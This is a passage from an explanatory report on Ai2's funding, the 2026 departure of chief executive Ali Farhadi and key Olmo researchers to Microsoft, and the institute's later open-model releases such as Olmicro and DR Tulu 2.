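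Most developers have strong reasons not to publish their training data. Farhadi told the Associated Press that this data was probably their most valuable property, and that some of it might be "a little bit" questionable. Publishing it also invites copyright complaints, since authors can search it for their own work. Farhadi argued to the Senate forum that training on copyrighted text was fair use, but that the law discouraged openness by offering developers no safe harbour.

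Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training Olmo 3 Think 32B at $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips at $2 per chip per hour. That figure leaves out most of the earlier experiments. Ai2 estimated in *Open by design* (2026) that exploratory work could take up 82% of a training effort. If that held for Olmo 3, the total would be around $15 million before salaries.

Ai2 used the 82% figure to argue for openness, since other laboratories can skip experiments that Ai2 has already run and documented. The argument makes sense for the field as a whole, but Ai2 has to pay for experiments that benefit other laboratories. When GeekWire asked Farhadi in 2025 why Ai2 had not had a moment of fame like DeepSeek's, he said, "We're not selling anything." He meant it as a point of pride, but without sales, Ai2 needed a donor or a grant for every new Olmo. OMAI's funding averages about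 $30 million a year, less than a third of Ai2's 2022 budget.

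## Why did Farhadi leave in 2026, and what happened to the open-model work?

Ai2 told its staff on 12 March 2026 that Farhadi was leaving, and his last day was 13 March. He had been chief executive for just over two and a half years. Bill Hilf, who had helped choose him in 2023 and now chaired the board, told GeekWire that they had been discussing the change for about six months. The talks therefore began around September 2025, about a month after Ai2 won the OMAI funding and two months before it released Olmo 3.

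### The reason Hilf gave

Hilf said Farhadi wanted to do research at the frontier of large-scale AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing power. When GeekWire asked why Farhadi couldn't do that at Ai2, Hilf answered that "extreme-scale open model research" was extraordinarily expensive and very hard to do inside a nonprofit. The board had to consider whether trying to keep up with the technology giants was the best use of donors' money.

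Ai2's budget supports Hilf's point about cost. The institute could keep training models like Olmo 3, but it could not compete with a company that spent several billion dollars a year. However, Ai2 had never trained a model at the scale Hilf was talking about, and it could still afford the kind of model it was known for. Cost alone therefore doesn't explain why many of the people who built those models left too.

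Farhadi gave no reason in his farewell statement. He called leading Ai2 "a true privilege" and listed its accomplishments: more than 300 models and other releases, more than 33 million downloads, the investments from the NSF and Nvidia, and its part in the Cancer AI Alliance, a group led by Seattle's Fred Hutch Cancer Center. He said Ai2 was entering its next phase "from a position of real strength". Hilf said Ai2 had the money for everything it planned to do in 2026, and that Farhadi had wanted to make sure of this before he left.

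Unlike Etzioni, Farhadi gave up his seat on the board. Chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht, who had worked with him at Xnor.ai and Apple, also left.

Clark became interim chief executive for the second time, and the board started another search. Hilf said the board wanted someone with scientific depth, experience managing a nonprofit and a passion for open science, and admitted that few people have all three. In 2023 the board had put more weight on range of experience.

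### How Ai2's funding changed

Ai2's money came first from Vulcan and then from Allen's estate. GeekWire's *What's next for the Allen Institute for AI?* still listed the estate as a funder in 2025, along with other donors. By March 2026, Ai2's main backer was the Fund for Science and Technology (FFST), Allen's $3.1 billion foundation, which launched publicly in August 2025. FFST funds work in AI, bioscience and the environment. Its chief executive, Lynda Stuart, is a physician-scientist who used to lead the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design.

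Anonymous sources familiar with the situation told GeekWire that FFST was also changing how it funded Ai2. Instead of receiving an annual sum for its work as a whole, Ai2 would have to submit proposals. The sources expected FFST to favour practical uses of AI over open-source foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt.

Funding by proposal would matter even if the total stayed the same. When a donor pays for the whole institute, the chief executive decides how much goes to Olmo. With proposals, the donor can accept a project on climate or cancer and turn down the next Olmo. A base model is hard to justify in a proposal because most of its benefits come later and go to people outside the institute. Farhadi had put open AI first, and the new system would have let FFST reorder his priorities.

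GeekWire wrote that the change helped explain why researchers who worked on model development had left. FFST's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the move to proposals, replying that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the foundation was still developing its broader strategies.

The timing fits the sources' account, since Farhadi's talks with Hilf began soon after FFST's launch, but none of the people who left has publicly blamed FFST. Hilf's explanation and the sources' account could both be true, because a board that doubted the value of competing at the frontier and a donor that preferred applied work would have limited Farhadi in much the same way. Even if FFST had been willing to spend its entire $3.1 billion on Ai2's frontier work, the money would not have lasted long, because companies at the frontier spend billions a year.

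FFST prefers applied work, but it still supports open research. It backs a biological design project in which researchers from the Allen Institute (a separate bioscience nonprofit), the University of Washington and Fred Hutch will build open models and datasets, according to the Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*. Etzioni claimed in 2022 that the estate would support Ai2 in perpetuity, and FFST could do so without funding another Olmo.

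### The move to Microsoft

Later in March, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi, Lebrecht, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, who had led Molmo's development. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna would keep their university posts. The week before, Hajishirzi had represented Ai2 at an Nvidia conference, where she joined Nvidia's chief executive on a panel about the future of open models.

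They were joining Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI. He had formed a Superintelligence team in November 2025 to build Microsoft's own advanced models, so that the company would depend less on OpenAI.

GeekWire found that at least ten former Ai2 people were at Microsoft by May. The other six were Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. GeekWire said the group included the core of the Olmo effort. Groeneveld was the first author of the original Olmo paper, and Walsh and Soldaini were the first two authors listed on the OLMo 2 paper. Microsoft confirmed that the recruits were working on the Superintelligence team's main mission and on post-training.

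An Ai2 spokesperson called the losses "a small number of departures", and ten people is about 5% of the staff. But several of the people who had just left together were among the few anywhere who have trained a large language model from scratch and then published everything needed to repeat it.

Nathan Lambert, who had led Ai2's post-training work, left separately by the start of June. He wrote in Interconnects that after Olmo 3 came out in November 2025 "it was clear that some changes were coming", and that he never got another big post-training project started. He did not say what the changes were or mention FFST. His account is still useful because it is signed and dates the shift to months before Farhadi resigned.

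Lambert said he needed a new start, and he planned to keep working on open models. He thought Ai2 still had plenty of resources and that its research culture would survive what he called "the rebuild", but he urged his colleagues to keep trying to influence the cutting edge of AI. He blamed a system that made it hard for scientists to get support for ambitious work in the public interest, not the researchers who were moving to industry, as he had nearly done himself.

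### Farhadi's work at Microsoft

When GeekWire interviewed Farhadi in August 2026, he was a corporate vice president and head of the Superintelligence team. The team had already built models for coding, cybersecurity and image generation. Farhadi said his priority was to build high-quality models, both general and specialised.

Microsoft is developing one of the specialised models, for healthcare, with the Mayo Clinic, using the clinic's data. The approach, which Microsoft calls "frontier tuning", customises an advanced model for one organisation and keeps that organisation's data and working methods out of shared models. Farhadi said that choosing a specialised model was "just a no-brainer" if it could do a job as well as a bigger one at a fraction of the cost.

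He also expected companies to compete more on cost, reliability, specialisation and deployment than on building ever larger models to win benchmarks. That is a little surprising, because Hilf said Farhadi had left Ai2 to work at the largest scale. The two are compatible, since Microsoft also builds general models at a scale Ai2 could not afford. When he joined Microsoft, Farhadi described the attraction more broadly, as a chance to go "beyond what a frontier lab can do alone". Microsoft had the computers to train models and the data, software and corporate customers to put them to use.

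Some researchers inside the company had a less flattering view of Microsoft AI. *The End of AI Frontiers* (Langford, 2026) describes what happened when Microsoft moved a research group Langford had helped found into Microsoft AI that September. He wrote that the leaders who had come from the startup Inflection believed in scaling, "and aggressively not research". Langford was unhappy about the reorganisation, and Farhadi did not come from Inflection, so this is weak evidence about Farhadi's own team.

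Farhadi told GeekWire that he personally remained "a big advocate of open source". He added that since his time at Ai2, Western developers had released more credible open models and businesses were forming around them. He did not rule out an open-source or open-weight release from Microsoft, but GeekWire saw no sign of one in the near term. Microsoft has not open-sourced its frontier models. The Mayo Clinic model would be very hard to open by the standard Farhadi set in 2023, because he would have to publish the clinical data.

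### What continued at Ai2

Clark set out his plans in a Q&A that Ai2 published on 4 May. GeekWire summarised them as longer-term research, open models and applied AI, in areas such as scientific discovery, robotics and environmental science. Clark said Allen had wanted Ai2 to advance science and benefit the world and, "critically", to do so in the open.

Three days later Ai2 announced that the computing cluster for OMAI was running. Noah Smith still led the programme. Iz Beltagy, the second author of the first Olmo paper, returned to Ai2 as the Olmo team's new research lead. He said the team planned to work on new model designs, models that handle several kinds of data from the start, larger-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning. Olmo researchers were also asking scientists what they needed from the next models.

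Hilf had said the change of chief executive would not affect OMAI's outside funding. That funding gives Ai2 a way to pay for open models for several more years, even if FFST prefers other projects. It does not replace a general budget, because the programme is for science and covers only part of Ai2's spending.

Much of Ai2's work since March has been applied, but most of it is still open. On 5 May Ai2 released MolmoAct 2, a model that controls robots. It published the model's weights and training scripts, along with more than 700 hours of demonstrations by two-armed robots, which it described as the largest open dataset of the kind. A company that Ai2 hired to test the model ranked it above four competitors on seven of eight tasks. A laboratory at Stanford's medical school has tried it for routine steps in gene-editing experiments, such as moving samples between stations.

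Google is also giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, for a climate model (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The model will build on NeuralGCM, a Google weather model. Ai2 plans to add the ocean, make the model reliable in a warmer world and release the training code, so that researchers can project the climate five to 50 years ahead. Ai2's job advert *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation* mentions a "reinvigorated partnerships function", and the role includes building a system for finding and judging partners.

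Another advert, Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, describes CellOLMo, a project that joins applied and foundational work. It will combine an open language model such as Olmo with data on gene activity in single brain cells, starting with an Alzheimer's disease atlas. The researchers want to find out whether a model that has also learned from biological text does better than one trained only on the cell data. Ai2 needs to maintain good open language models for projects like this, and a donor interested in medicine might well pay for them.

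Outside researchers have kept using the models that the departed researchers built. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) described a study in which Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions in the training data can make models seem to have improved more than they have.

### New models without a new large Olmo

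Ai2 made four open releases in one week, starting on 30 November with Olmicro, a set of five fully open base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* explained that researchers had asked for small models they could study on modest hardware. All five share one design and training recipe, and Ai2 saved 1,707 checkpoints so that researchers can see at what model size and point in training an ability appears. The trend line Ai2 fitted to the four smaller models' scores predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points.

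On Ai2's tests, the largest Olmicro model averaged 56.5, against 56.7 for SmolLM3, a slightly bigger model trained on more than twice as many tokens. But Olmicro is a much smaller project than Olmo 3. Ai2 trained the largest Olmicro in about a week on 128 chips, less than 2% of the chip time that Olmo 3 Think 32B needed, though the chips were newer.

DR Tulu 2, a research agent with 4 billion parameters, followed on 1 December. It searches for sources, reads them and writes an answer. Developers usually train such agents by letting them practise on the live web through paid search services, and one training run can generate about 10 million queries. Ai2 instead collected the web pages in advance and let the agent search the stored copies. In the comparison published in Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, this cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average search wait per practice attempt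 from 186 seconds to 0.8.

The agent worked just as well when it moved to the live web. Across ten tests it beat the strongest earlier open agent by an average of 9.7 points. Ai2 released the weights, the training software and the simulated search environments. Ai2 probably used another developer's base model, as it did for Tülu 3, since it has no recent base model of that size.

The other two releases were MolmoWeb 2, a family of agents that operate websites, and Molmo 3, which adds an understanding of three-dimensional space to Ai2's image and video models. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) announced weights and training data for versions with up to 27 billion parameters. *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026) announced open weights, data and code.

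By 5 December 2026, Ai2 had not released a successor to the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. In March, the month Farhadi left, it published Olmo Hybrid, a fully open 7-billion-parameter model. In October it released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. That release and Beltagy's plans for larger-scale pretraining suggest that the team still hopes to build a large model. The wait is not yet unusual, since 13 months passed between the first Olmo and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, although the people who trained those models were still at Ai2 then.

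Ai2 had not announced a permanent chief executive by that date either. AI Engineer's profile of the institute, which cites download figures from August 2026, lists Clark as interim chief executive. His second term had lasted almost nine months by early December, one month less than his first.
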